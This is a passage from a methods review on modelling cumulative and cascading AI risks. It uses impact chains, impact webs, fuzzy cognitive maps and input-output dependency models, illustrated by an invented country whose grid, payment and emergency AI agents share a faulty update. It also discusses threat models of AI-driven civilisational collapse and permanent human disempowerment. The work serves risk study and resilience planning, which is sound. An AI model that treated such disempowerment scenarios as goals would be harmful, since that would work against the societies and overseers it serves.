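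Darius and colleagues base much of this scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. They know of no welfare system that yet uses many interacting agents, and they present the scenario as a look ahead. It ends in lost trust and a divided society, which is not in itself a catastrophe. It is most useful to an accumulative scenario as an account of how vulnerability could grow without any outage. For example, people who have learned to avoid the authorities may also avoid them when a flood warning arrives.

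### Separate evidence for each step

A long chain of plausible events can seem more convincing than it should. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, guard against this by asking for separate evidence that a failure would start, that it would spread, that people would fail to stop it, and that society would fail to recover. Like nuclear engineers, they also distinguish failures that share a cause from failures that spread from one system to another.

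Some made-up numbers show why each step needs its own evidence. Suppose the invented country has a 1% chance each year of a faulty AI update. If that happens, there is a 20% chance that the failure spreads to all three networks, then a 10% chance that nobody contains it, and then a 1% chance that the country never recovers:

1% × 20% × 10% × 1% = 1 in 500,000 per year

Engineers could test updates and simulate outages to estimate the first two figures more accurately. The last figure, the chance of never recovering, has the least evidence behind it, and hardly anything would help them improve it. Yet the total risk depends heavily on this figure. If it were 50% rather than 1%, the total risk would be fifty times higher, or 1 in 10,000 per year.

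Sienicki and Sienicki consider three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment. They split the probability of reaching any of them into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term. An analyst who studies only disasters has in effect set that term to zero.

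The formula also helps avoid a mistake in judging safety measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better backup systems cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and the chance of a catastrophe with permanent loss from 2% to 1%. The share of catastrophes that cause permanent loss rises from 20% to 25%, because the backups mostly prevented milder ones. Someone who looked only at that share would conclude that the backups had made things worse, even though they halved the chance of a catastrophe with permanent loss.

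Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, but their framework can be used to check an argument. By its standard, MISTER has some evidence for spread, little for failed intervention and almost none for failed recovery.

### Past collapses and recovery

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that an accumulative collapse would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

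Connections between regions are a good reason to think failures could spread widely, but a weak reason to think the damage would be permanent. The COVID-19 pandemic reached almost every country, and most economies recovered. Connections can also help with recovery, because undamaged regions can send food, engineers and spare parts. That help would be unavailable if every region collapsed at once, so a scenario of permanent collapse has to show that this would happen.

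Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger argument for permanence. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell because they relied on people, but a regime that relied on AI might survive. This argument is hard to apply to MISTER, because a blackout long enough to end civilisation would also shut down the data centres and make human labour valuable again.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Analysts can avoid much of this difficulty by studying a less extreme outcome, such as the loss of power and payments across a country for a year. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns catastrophes in general, and past recoveries do not count against that version.

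### Whether anyone could track or refute it

Kasirzadeh discusses one other objection, that so many small effects would be impossible to track or predict. She answers that complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex and people can use a model that reflects this to decide what to monitor. She proposes watching for early warning signs and running simulations.

Even a realistic sketch like hers is hard to test. It has no fixed timescale and allows for temporary recoveries, so a bad year could count as erosion and a good year as a brief respite. She leaves setting thresholds to later work and acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models and check them against data. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds the difficulty that harm from everyday AI use can build up through repetition and feedback without any single event that clearly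 breaks a safety requirement.

It is better to test the individual parts of these scenarios. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time, how often intervention then works, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI.

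The invented country could run such a test by having its grid staff restore power by hand in a yearly drill. If they took four hours in both the first and tenth years, despite relying on AI throughout, the claim that reliance on AI erodes recovery would be wrong for that grid. If they took two days in the tenth year, the claim would have some support. Neither result would show whether civilisation was going to collapse, but researchers could use either one in a model.

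### What a model must represent

To cover these scenarios, a model needs at least the following:

- Shared causes, such as a faulty update or a biased dataset.
- Spread from one system to the next, including how long a failure must last before it spreads and what might stop it.
- Eroded recovery, so that the same power cut can do more damage in the tenth year than in the first.
- Feedback that can worsen the damage or limit it, including repairs, new laws, strikes and panic.
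- An endpoint that the analyst defines in advance, with room for outcomes that a society can reach without a disaster.

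## Impact chains and impact webs

An impact chain is a diagram that links hazards, exposure, vulnerability and successive impacts to a risk. It doesn't require probabilities, so a team can draw one for a danger with little data. An impact chain can show shared causes and how failures spread from one system to the next, both of which a model of accumulative scenarios needs. It can't show feedback, which is one reason researchers developed a looser diagram called an impact web.

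### How to build an impact chain

Eurac Research, an institute in northern Italy, helped develop impact chains for studies of how vulnerable the Alps are to climate change. Other teams took up the method but drew their diagrams differently, and many chains were available only as pictures in old reports. *Impact Chains* (Pittore, Cocuccioni et al., 2026) sets out common rules for drawing them, to make them easier to compare and reuse.

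A team first writes down the chain's purpose, the place and period it covers, and the systems that could be harmed. It then gathers knowledge from documents and workshops with experts and local people. The guidelines recommend using both documents and workshops because academic papers tend to cover hazards and impacts better than local vulnerabilities.

The team sorts what it has learned into seven types of factor. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability have their usual meanings. An impact is a harmful consequence of a hazard or of another impact. A measure is something people can do to reduce the harm. An underlying risk driver is a wider condition, such as population growth, that nobody can change within the scope of the chain. A key risk comes at the end of the chain and combines the impacts that matter most.

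In one of the guidelines' examples, heatwaves (a hazard) make people ill (an impact), and their illness increases demand for healthcare (a further impact). A lack of cool shelters (a vulnerability) makes the illness worse, and social inequality (an underlying driver) contributes to that lack.

The guidelines allow only certain arrows between factors:

| From | Can connect to |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Another hazard, an impact |
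| Impact | Another impact, exposed people or systems, a key risk |
| Vulnerability | An impact, another vulnerability |
| Measure | An impact, a vulnerability |
| Underlying risk driver | Exposure, a vulnerability, another underlying driver |

For each arrow, the team records a description, its sources and a confidence rating. Confidence is low if the team has no data or only newspaper articles, medium if it has support such as expert opinion, and high if it has official data, scientific papers or several credible sources. Confidence is different from likelihood. Engineers can be very confident that a burst dam would flood the valley below, even if the dam will probably never burst. Where one event leads to another, the team also records the time lag, from "minutes to hours" up to "months to years".

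People can read the finished chain forward from a hazard to see what it could lead to, or backward from a risk to see everything that contributes to it. Reading backward is more useful for someone who has to protect a particular hospital or network, whichever hazard threatens it.

### A chain for a faulty AI update

Suppose the government of the invented country wants to know which backup arrangements to require over the next two years. The chain covers the three networks and everyone who relies on them. All entries in this table, including the confidence ratings, are illustrative.

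| Link | Time lag | Confidence | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update (hazard) → grid agents cut the power (impact) | Minutes to hours | Low | Update one network at a time |
| Faulty model update → payment agents reject valid transfers (impact) | Minutes to hours | Low | Update one network at a time |
| Faulty model update → emergency agents misroute calls (impact) | Minutes to hours | Low | Keep a different AI model ready |
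| Power cut → payments network stops (impact) | Hours to days | High | Install larger batteries |
| Lost manual skills (vulnerability) → longer power cut | Not applicable | Medium | Hold regular drills |
| Single AI supplier (vulnerability) → all three agent failures | Not applicable | Medium | Add a second supplier |
| Failed payments and emergency calls → people go without food or medical help (key risk) | Hours to days | Medium | Store cash and radios |

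A list of threats might include "faulty update to the payment agents", and the payments company might respond by switching to another AI model. The chain shows that a long power cut would also stop payments, whichever model the company used.

The time lags suggest a way to block that route. Suppose the payments network's batteries last eight hours. Payments continue if the grid's staff can restore power by hand in four hours, but stop if the staff have lost their manual skills and need two days. Drills in restoring power by hand at the grid company therefore protect another company's payments network. Both companies could easily miss this if each listed only its own threats. The drills would also help if a storm or a cyberattack cut the power.

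Real disasters provide some evidence for the later links. Bahmani's *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* reviews 43 cascading disasters from 1980 to 2025. The initial hazard most often led to a failure of technology or infrastructure. Close dependence between systems and a lack of backup capacity together made up 72% of the coded links between failures and underlying weaknesses. The more complex cascades averaged 7.6 steps and the moderate ones 6.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bahmani concludes that severity depends less on the length of a chain than on which functions fail, although the sample may be too small to detect a real difference in length.

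The review included only disasters that had already cascaded, so it can't show how often closely connected systems with few backups survive a shock. It also provides no evidence that a faulty update would disable three networks at once. The first links in the AI chain are the new ones, and a team would need other evidence about them.

### Limits of impact chains

A chain on its own does not show how likely anything is. The chain above would look the same whether the three networks failed together once a century or once in a million years. Pittore and colleagues suggest that analysts could turn some of the impacts into variables in a Bayesian network, but they would then need probabilities, which the chain does not require.

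The guidelines also warn that impact chains are not causal networks. An arrow from a hazard to an impact may represent a cause, but an arrow from a vulnerability does not. For example, farmers who don't own their land may suffer more from a flood, but not owning it didn't cause the flood. The distinction isn't always clear, though. If skilled staff would have restored the power in four hours, the loss of their skills caused most of a two-day power cut.

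A more serious problem for accumulative scenarios is that chains do not represent feedback loops. The rules do not allow an arrow from an impact to a vulnerability, so the diagram cannot show an outage that uses up the repair budget and leaves the grid weaker. A team could partly get around this by drawing a separate chain for each year and updating the vulnerabilities by hand. That might be good enough for slow erosion, but not for a loop that finishes within a day.

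The rules also fit natural hazards better than software failures. Under them, measures can reduce vulnerabilities and impacts, but no arrow leads from a measure to a hazard. This makes sense for an earthquake, which nobody can prevent. But a developer can prevent a faulty update by testing it properly, so an AI version of the method should allow arrows from measures to hazards.

Finally, the guidelines call for validating a chain by consulting people rather than by testing its predictions. Specialists review the factors, links and evidence, and a broader audience comments on whether the chain is clear and relevant. The team then revises the chain and records what it changed and why. Consultation can catch mistakes, such as when an engineer points out that the payments network has its own generator. But a group can agree on a chain with a missing link. Fukushima's planners might well have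 approved a chain that left out a crisis at several reactors at once.

### Impact webs

In *Impact Webs*, Sparkes, Cotti and colleagues (2025) set out to overcome some of these limits. They kept the basic parts of an impact chain but allowed arrows to form loops, an idea they took from other diagrams of complex systems. A web can also cover several sectors and include causes far from the place under study.

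Impact webs include people's responses to a hazard and any harm those responses do. When Cyclone Amphan hit the Sundarbans region of India and Bangladesh in May 2020, people had to crowd into shelters when they also needed to stay apart to limit the spread of COVID-19. *Unravelling complexity through Impact Webs*, by Sparkes, Hagenlocher and colleagues, uses this as an example of conflicting responses. A planner who considered only the cyclone or only the virus would miss the conflict.

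An impact web also traces vulnerability further back, to its root causes. If corruption kept anyone from building an early-warning system, the missing system is a driver of risk and the corruption is a root cause. Root causes are often hard for a local disaster manager to change, but leaving them out of the web can make a problem look easier to fix than it is.

More unusually, webs record risks that did not materialise, such as an expected food shortage that never came. Without these entries, a study of a disaster would include only the harm that happened, and measures that worked would be easy to overlook. But each entry depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, which is hard to check.

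To build a web, researchers start with one event as a "seed" and add its direct impacts, then the knock-on impacts, the responses, the drivers and the root causes. They draw simple links first because people find it hard to begin with feedback loops. Participants in a first workshop add and correct elements, and those in a second check the logic and look for ways to reduce the risk. The researchers then simplify the diagram and write a short narrative to go with it.

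Sparkes and colleagues tested the method between June and September 2021 in five places, each time with COVID-19 as the seed:

- In the Cox's Bazar humanitarian camp in Bangladesh, they looked at how the pandemic affected people who already faced severe inequality.
- In the Indian Sundarbans, they studied the overlap with Cyclone Amphan and the delays between causes and effects.
- In Indonesia, they worked at the national scale and focused on social protection.
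- In Togo's Maritime Region, they traced links between towns and the countryside and between Togo and other countries.
- In Guayaquil, Ecuador, they studied how the pandemic and other hazards overwhelmed a crowded city.

Many participants said the workshops helped them understand impacts outside their own field. This is useful when, for example, a grid engineer and a hospital manager have never compared plans, but it is not evidence that the webs were accurate.

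### Guayaquil during the pandemic

Guayaquil confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 29 February 2020. Five years of austerity had left its hospitals short of staff and equipment, and many residents lived in overcrowded housing. Flooding had also increased the number of patients with insect-borne diseases. Health workers lacked protective equipment, and many caught the virus and died, which put more pressure on the hospitals. The health system collapsed, and bodies lay in the streets. Excess mortality in March was five times that of March 2019.

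Some responses did further harm. Guayaquil depends heavily on its port, so closing the international borders shut down much of its economy. Many people with informal jobs lost their income, and no scheme protected their employment. Domestic violence rose sharply during the lockdown, and crowded homes made social distancing difficult. The national government kept control of testing, which made it harder for the city to set up its own.

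The government responded to the economic damage with more austerity. The new measures and allegations of corruption increased people's distrust, and widespread protests broke out in May. This sequence would have been hard to represent in an impact chain, because it runs from a policy through a health crisis and an economic crisis back to more of the same policy.

The city did avoid the food shortages that hit others in the region. Sparkes and colleagues attribute this to the city's own food production. Public bodies and private companies also worked together more closely because state coordination was poor.

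The Guayaquil web usefully describes how a health crisis became an economic and political one. It is weaker evidence that webs can reveal a crisis in advance, because the researchers drew it after the worst had happened. Their recommendations include better coordination, stronger social protection, investment in monitoring and clearer communication. These are sensible but would apply after almost any disaster.

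Sparkes and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Different participants would produce a different web, even for the same hazards in the same city. Powerful participants can influence what goes into it. Deciding where a web should stop is hard because the effects of a pandemic reach almost everything. The finished web also does not show how likely or severe each effect is.

### A feedback loop and a harmful response in the AI example

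In the invented country, a web could include the following loop. An outage leaves the grid company with a backlog of work. Managers cancel the next manual drill so that staff can catch up. The staff's skills fade, so the next outage lasts longer and leaves an even larger backlog. An impact chain could include the lost skills as a vulnerability but could not show that outages were making the loss worse. An analyst who sees the loop in the web could propose a simple rule that managers may not cancel drills after an outage.

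The web could also include a response that itself causes harm. Suppose a faulty update makes the grid's agents behave dangerously, while the emergency network's agents still work. The government doesn't know how far the fault has spread, so it orders all three networks to shut down their agents. The shutdown stops the bad switching decisions, but it also stops the agents that route ambulance calls, and there are too few trained people to replace them. Someone who analysed only the AI fault would probably see only the benefits of a fast shutdown.

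The web gives the government reason to prepare a separate shutdown plan for each network and to train people to route calls by hand. It does not imply that the government should leave the agents running, because waiting could be worse if the emergency agents are about to fail too. The government would need numerical estimates to compare the harm from shutting down with the harm from waiting.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

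A fuzzy cognitive map adds rough numbers to such a diagram by giving each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that an increase in one factor increases the other, a negative weight means that it reduces the other, and a weight near zero means a weak effect. "Fuzzy" refers to these degrees of influence between no effect and full effect.

Suppose experts give the shutdown order these invented weights:

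- The order reduces dangerous switching by the grid's agents (−0.8), which harms people (+0.5).
- The order increases failures of emergency calls (+0.6), which harm people more (+0.9).

Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results gives the total effect on harm:

(−0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.9) = −0.40 + 0.54 = +0.14

With these weights, the total is 0.14, so the shutdown does slightly more harm than good. If trained staff could take over most of the calls, the weight of 0.6 might fall to 0.2. The total would then be −0.40 + 0.18 = −0.22, and the shutdown would reduce harm. The units are arbitrary, so these totals are not numbers of deaths or probabilities. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which guess the answer depends on.

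A map with feedback needs repeated calculation. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, describe the usual method, in which each factor has a level from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A factor's next level depends on the levels of its causes, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow:

next level = Φ(sum of each cause's level × its weight)

Φ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A computer repeatedly updates every factor this way until the map reaches a steady state or a repeating cycle, though some maps never reach either. A step need not correspond to a day or a year, so a four-step cycle does not mean that a crisis will occur every four years.

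Panda and colleagues had language models draw such maps from text, including a newspaper essay about AI by the diplomat Henry Kissinger and colleagues. One model found 15 factors in the essay and another 20. The combined map had 24, so the two had only 11 in common. The first model's map settled into a four-step cycle, absent from the essay, in which the use of generative AI rises and falls in waves. Newer language models might produce more similar maps, but such a map would still represent what Kissinger and his colleagues believed about AI, which could be wrong.

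### A map from emergency managers

Maps can also combine the views of people with practical experience. In *How Hazards Turn Into Disasters* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Aydin and Comes of Delft University of Technology surveyed emergency managers and similar professionals about ten factors that affect how bad a disaster becomes. Of the 177 responses, 104 were complete enough to use. Respondents chose phrases such as "strongly increases" or "weakly decreases", which the researchers converted into weights. High exposure to a hazard had a weight of +0.69 on the number of people affected, and active civil protection agencies had a weight of −0.61.

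The researchers then let each factor be absent, half present or fully present, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. For each one, they added the direct effects to one round of knock-on effects:

C = (x + xA)D

Here x lists the starting levels of the ten factors, A holds the weights between the factors, and D holds the weights from the factors to two outcomes, the number of people affected and the economic losses. The result, C, gives a score for each outcome.

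Only 124 combinations produced extreme results. None of them included fully active civil protection or fully available disaster financing, and none resulted from a single factor. The researchers take the last finding as support for tackling several factors at once, which may be good advice. But the finding largely follows from the arithmetic. The formula adds up the effects of ten factors, so only combinations with many bad conditions can score as extreme. The researchers acknowledge that the emphasis on civil protection may also reflect the respondents, most of whom work in that field.

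Some of the weights also look odd. In the map, low economic development makes buildings slightly safer (−0.23). This may be because respondents rated only the links among the five factors they considered most important, so very few people may have rated the links between less popular factors. The map is better evidence of what emergency managers believe than of what turns a hazard into a disaster. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that some links are not causal and that the map is unsuitable for prediction.

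### Who should attend a workshop on an AI catastrophe

Participants in Guayaquil could draw on their experience of a pandemic, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe of the kind in these scenarios. Even related experience is scarce; only a small share of the Delft respondents had dealt with a cyberattack.

Inviting a wide range of people helps, but they may still overlook unfamiliar hazards. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, chose 36 experts from different fields to map risks to health in the United Kingdom from air pollution, disease and food insecurity. The experts and the project team produced 39 cascades. Participants were keen to discuss current problems, such as labour shortages, and tended to neglect others, including cybersecurity risks from AI. This is not too surprising, since AI was not the project's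 subject. The project also largely left out compounding risks, because it broke the problem into separate cascades.

Better evidence for diversity comes from a more familiar setting. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge*, combined maps drawn by people with different kinds of knowledge about a fishery. More diverse groups produced better maps, as long as the researchers combined the individual maps carefully. The researchers could judge the results against a scientific model of the fishery. No such benchmark exists for an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so an organiser could not tell whether a diverse group had produced a better map or only a larger one.

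One solution is to recruit people who understand each link. AI engineers know how quickly an update reaches customers and how to reverse it. Grid operators know how to restart a network by hand, and payments staff know what happens when the batteries run down. Ambulance crews know which patients die first when the phones fail. Residents may know things these experts don't, such as which neighbours depend on electric medical equipment.

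The organiser should also watch for conflicts of interest. The AI supplier would probably know most about the hazard, but it would have a commercial reason to leave "single AI supplier" off the list of vulnerabilities. Asking participants to draw their own diagrams before they meet would make it harder for one confident expert to decide how the group frames the problem.

This approach works best for the middle of the chain, because blackouts and payment failures have happened before. It works less well for the first link, because the engineers may never have seen one fault disable agents in three different networks. For the last link, where a long outage becomes a permanent collapse, there is nobody with experience to invite.

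## Dependency maps and models of cascading failure

An impact chain can show that a power cut stops payments, but not how much of the payments network fails when the country loses a tenth of its electricity. To estimate this, infrastructure engineers map what each network needs from the others, then calculate how far a loss in one would spread. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, but finding the numbers for it is much harder, especially where AI is involved.

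### Four kinds of dependency

The Virginia Department of Emergency Management distinguishes a dependency, which runs one way, from an interdependency, which runs both ways. Telecoms companies depend on the power grid. Energy and water companies are interdependent, because energy companies need water for cooling and water companies need energy for pumping and treatment.

Engineers often sort these links into the four kinds defined in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). A Penn State World Campus course on health care reprints the paper's definitions and examples.

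In a physical dependency, one network needs a material product of another. For example, a railway carries coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. In a cyber dependency, a network needs information that reaches it through computer systems, such as the signals a control room sends to operate distant switches on the grid.

Networks have a geographic dependency when a single local event could damage all of them. For example, a fire on a road bridge could cut the road as well as a power line and a fibre-optic cable hanging under it, even if the three don't otherwise affect each other.

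Logical dependencies cover everything else, and they often work through human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and roads become congested. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, though logical ones matter too. Other classifications call similar links "policy" or "societal".

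### Where a shared AI model fits

The kind of dependency a shared AI model creates depends on how the networks use it. Suppose the agents for the invented country's grid, payments and emergency communications all send requests to one provider's data centre. Each network then has a cyber dependency on the provider, and an outage there would stop all three sets of agents. The provider also needs electricity, so it and the grid are interdependent. During a long blackout, the grid's staff might need the agents to restore power while the agents can't run without it.

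If each network runs its own copy of the model on its own computers, an outage at the provider does no immediate harm. But the copies have the same faults, so one fault can hit all three networks even though nothing passes between them. This case is closer to the bridge, except that copies of a model can be a thousand kilometres apart. An engineer who looked for shared weaknesses by checking which equipment was close together would miss the shared fault.

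Networks that use unrelated models can still have a logical dependency. For example, a government might respond to a fault in the grid's agents by also shutting down the emergency network's agents.

A dependency map for AI should therefore have separate boxes for the provider, the model and the version, because a failure in each needs a different backup. A local copy of the model helps if the provider has an outage, but if the model itself is faulty, the network needs a different model, an earlier version or trained people.

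### The inoperability input-output model

A popular way to put numbers on a dependency map is the inoperability input-output model. According to Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, he and a colleague, Jiang, developed it in 2001 from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries supply one another. Leontief's equation is:

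x = Ax + f

Here x lists the output of each sector, Ax is what the sectors use up in supplying each other, and f is what remains for households and other final buyers. If the electricity sector produces 100 units and other sectors use 60, 40 remain.

Suppose a disaster reduces output by Δx and final purchases by Δf. Leontief's equation holds both before and after the disaster, so subtracting one version from the other gives:

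Δx = AΔx + Δf

Dividing each sector's loss by its normal output turns the losses into fractions. These fractions are the sectors' "inoperability", q. A sector that can do only 90% of its normal work has an inoperability of 10%. The entries in A need rescaling to match, by the method that *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) applies to power cuts. Each entry is multiplied by the normal output of the sector in its column and divided by that of the sector in its row. With A now standing for the rescaled table and c for the direct shock, the equation becomes:

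q = Aq + c

Each sector's total loss is the damage it suffers directly plus the damage it suffers because other sectors aren't working. An entry of 0.4 in A means that when one sector loses 10% of its function, another loses 4% as a result.

The equation separates cascades from common causes. The term A represents cascades, in which failure spreads from one sector to the next. A faulty AI update that hits several sectors at once appears in c as several simultaneous direct shocks. The equation doesn't give the probability that those shocks coincide, which has to be estimated statistically.

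### A 10% shock to three networks

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. In the invented country, electricity depends 0.2 on communications. Payments depend 0.4 on electricity and 0.3 on communications. Communications depend 0.5 on electricity and 0.1 on payments. A faulty update directly disables 10% of each network:

electricity = 0.2 × communications + 10%

payments = 0.4 × electricity + 0.3 × communications + 10%

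communications = 0.5 × electricity + 0.1 × payments + 10%

One way to solve these equations is in rounds, using a form of the model that *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out. In the first round, every network loses 10%. In the second, the loss rises to 12% for electricity (10% plus 0.2 × 10%), 17% for payments and 16% for communications. Each round's losses feed into the next. The increases get smaller each time, and the losses settle at about 14% for electricity, 21% for payments and 19% for communications.

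A computer can get the same answer in one step with q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. This works only if the knock-on effects shrink from round to round. The rounds don't represent hours or days, so the answer doesn't include how long the networks would take to fail.

The next table compares the combined shock with a 10% shock to each network alone.

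| Direct 10% shock to | Electricity loss | Payments loss | Communications loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | 11.3% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Payments only | 0.2% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Communications only | 2.3% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| All three | 13.8% | 21.2% | 19.0% |

Apart from rounding, the bottom row is the sum of the other three. This is true whatever numbers go into A, because the model is linear. Doubling a shock doubles the losses, and combining shocks adds their losses together.

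That makes the model a poor argument for studying hazards together. The links between networks more than double the loss in payments, from 10% to 21%, but an analyst could still get exactly the right answer by studying each shock separately, including its knock-on effects, and adding the results. If real networks behaved like this, single-threat analysis would need only a good dependency map.

### Thresholds

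Real networks often don't behave like this. Suppose the payments network can cope with a loss of up to 20%, but above that banks can't settle the day's transactions in time and the network stops. None of the single shocks in the table raises the payments loss above 10.4%. The combined shock raises it to 21.2%, so the network fails completely. With the payments loss at 100%, the loss in communications rises from 19% to 28% and the loss in electricity from 14% to 16%.

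No pair of shocks would stop payments either. The worst pair, electricity and payments, causes a loss of 17%. An analyst who checked every shock individually and in pairs, but no larger combinations, could wrongly conclude that the payments network was safe.

The threshold also changes which measures look worthwhile. If the emergency network switched to an AI model without the fault, the update would directly hit only the other two networks, and payments would keep running despite a loss of 17%. Spare capacity that raised the payments threshold to 25% would also keep payments running.

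These results are very sensitive to the threshold and to the assumed strength of the dependencies. With a threshold of 22%, the combined shock would not stop payments, while at 10%, a shock to payments alone would be enough to stop them. If the threshold stays at 20%, lowering the dependence of payments on electricity from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the loss to 19.8%, just below the threshold.

Someone has to measure the thresholds, and some are easy to find. Engineers choose and record the settings at which protective switches disconnect equipment on a power grid. A company can test how long its batteries last and run drills to find out how large a backlog its staff can clear in a day. The point at which worried customers start emptying cash machines is much harder to know in advance, and may change after every scare.

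### Sales figures and real dependence

Haimes took the entries in A from tables in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis records what industries buy from each other. The tables are official and detailed, and they take little work to use. He used them to model a nuclear explosion high above the northeastern United States, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and damage electronics over a wide area. In the model, which covered nearly 500 sectors, restoring power in 30 days rather than 60 saved $12 billion, and restoring the damaged equipment in 30 days rather than 60 saved about $8 billion. Results like these can help a government decide what to repair first, even if the exact figures are wrong.

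However, sales are a poor measure of how much one network needs another. When the entries come from these tables, the number linking electricity to communications is the share of the electricity industry's sales that goes to communications companies. This share measures how much business the electricity industry loses when those customers shut down, not whether the grid can run without telephones. That probably explains why coal and railways were among the worst-hit sectors in Haimes's power-outage results, since power stations buy coal and railways carry it.

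A payments network might spend 1% of its budget on electricity and stop completely without it. Its AI subscription could cost just as little. An analyst who built the invented country's map from sales figures would therefore see almost no dependence on the AI provider. The analyst would need to get the entries from engineers and tests instead. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) moves in this direction by using the model to trace failures between infrastructures rather than to estimate economic losses.

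Economists have also questioned whether the model is new. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reports Dietzenbacher and Miller's criticism that it is Leontief's ordinary model with losses expressed as percentages. The derivation above shows that they are right about the algebra. Percentages are convenient for engineers, but they add no information about how infrastructure fails.

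Haimes notes that the model is linear and static and leaves out substitution, so he recommends it for changes that are small relative to the economy and for cases where substitution doesn't matter much. He nevertheless used it to estimate that a week at the highest national terrorism alert, with lingering effects on spending, would cost $209 billion, compared with about $83 billion in losses to New York City from the attacks of 11 September 2001. A week of closures across the whole country is a large change, so this estimate is less reliable than the general point that a precaution can cost more than the event that prompts it.

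Substitutes can greatly reduce the effects of a failure. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes a pipeline in Washington State that ruptured in June 1999, leaked 277,000 gallons of gasoline and stayed shut for more than a year. Tanker trucks and barges carried fuel instead, so drivers could still buy it, though at a higher price. The basic model also averages over whole regions, although damage is often local. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, refineries farther from the storm damage received more crude oil than those close to it.

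Newer models fix some of these problems, though each improvement requires more data. Economists' general equilibrium models allow for substitution and for effects out of proportion to the shock. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio (2025), in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, track how disruption spreads over time through infrastructures that can be partly working.

### Sudden collapse in networks that depend on each other

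The payments threshold in the example is an assumption. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* that a threshold can also arise from how two networks are connected, without being assumed.

The model has two networks, which could represent power stations and the communications hubs that control them. Each station is paired with one hub. A station or hub works only if its partner works and it stays connected to the main cluster of its own network. The model starts with some stations failing at random. Their partner hubs fail, which cuts other hubs off from the main cluster. The stations paired with those hubs then fail, and failures continue to spread between the networks until they stop or nothing is left.

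The mathematics gives exact results for large random networks. If each station has four connections on average, removing 38% of the stations leaves about 37% of each network working, but removing 39% leaves neither network with a working main cluster. In a network of the same kind with no partner, the main cluster would shrink gradually and disappear only when 75% of the stations had been lost.

Well-connected hubs also stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, since most failures hit less important points. In a pair of networks, a major hub in one may depend on a poorly connected station in the other and fail along with it. Studying either network alone would therefore give the wrong idea about which designs are safe.

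This warning is important, but the model makes severe assumptions. Every station fails the moment its partner does, with no battery to keep it running. Nobody repairs anything or finds a substitute. A town cut off from the main grid loses power even if it has its own generator. The model also leaves out the flow of electricity, although real blackouts often spread when a failed line pushes its load onto others. In follow-up work, Buldyrev and others found that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough points depend on the other network. Local batteries and manual controls could therefore make a collapse gradual as well as delay it.

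For AI, the model is most relevant to the loop between the grid and the data centres that run AI agents. The 39% figure does not apply to that loop, because it has few data centres, many power lines and staff who can intervene. But a modeller could use the same reasoning on a map of the real connections to look for a threshold beyond which a small further loss causes sudden collapse.

### Records of real cascades

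Historical records suggest that large loops of this kind are uncommon. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious infrastructure disruptions worldwide, compiled from news reports up to June 2009. In Europe, cascades started mainly in energy and telecommunications, and in fewer sectors than many dependency models suggest. The reports hardly ever described failures that passed from one sector to another and back.

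There are exceptions, such as Italy's 2003 blackout, which Roelofsma cites in an inaugural lecture at The Hague University of Applied Sciences. The long chains in Bahmani's review don't show how far a typical failure spreads, because the review covered only disasters that had cascaded.

Loops are rare, but the predicted failure in the invented country depends on them. In its map, electricity depends on communications, and communications depend on payments. Without those two links, the combined shock would reduce payments by 18.5% rather than 21.2%, and the network would survive. An analyst who includes every conceivable dependency and gives each a moderate weight will tend to predict disasters that seldom happen.

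However, news reports probably miss some feedback loops. A journalist covering a blackout may not learn that dead phone lines delayed the repair crew. Common causes could be even harder to spot, because a fault in shared software might appear in the database as several unrelated incidents. The records also end in 2009, so they are of little use for understanding networks that now rely on cloud computing and AI.

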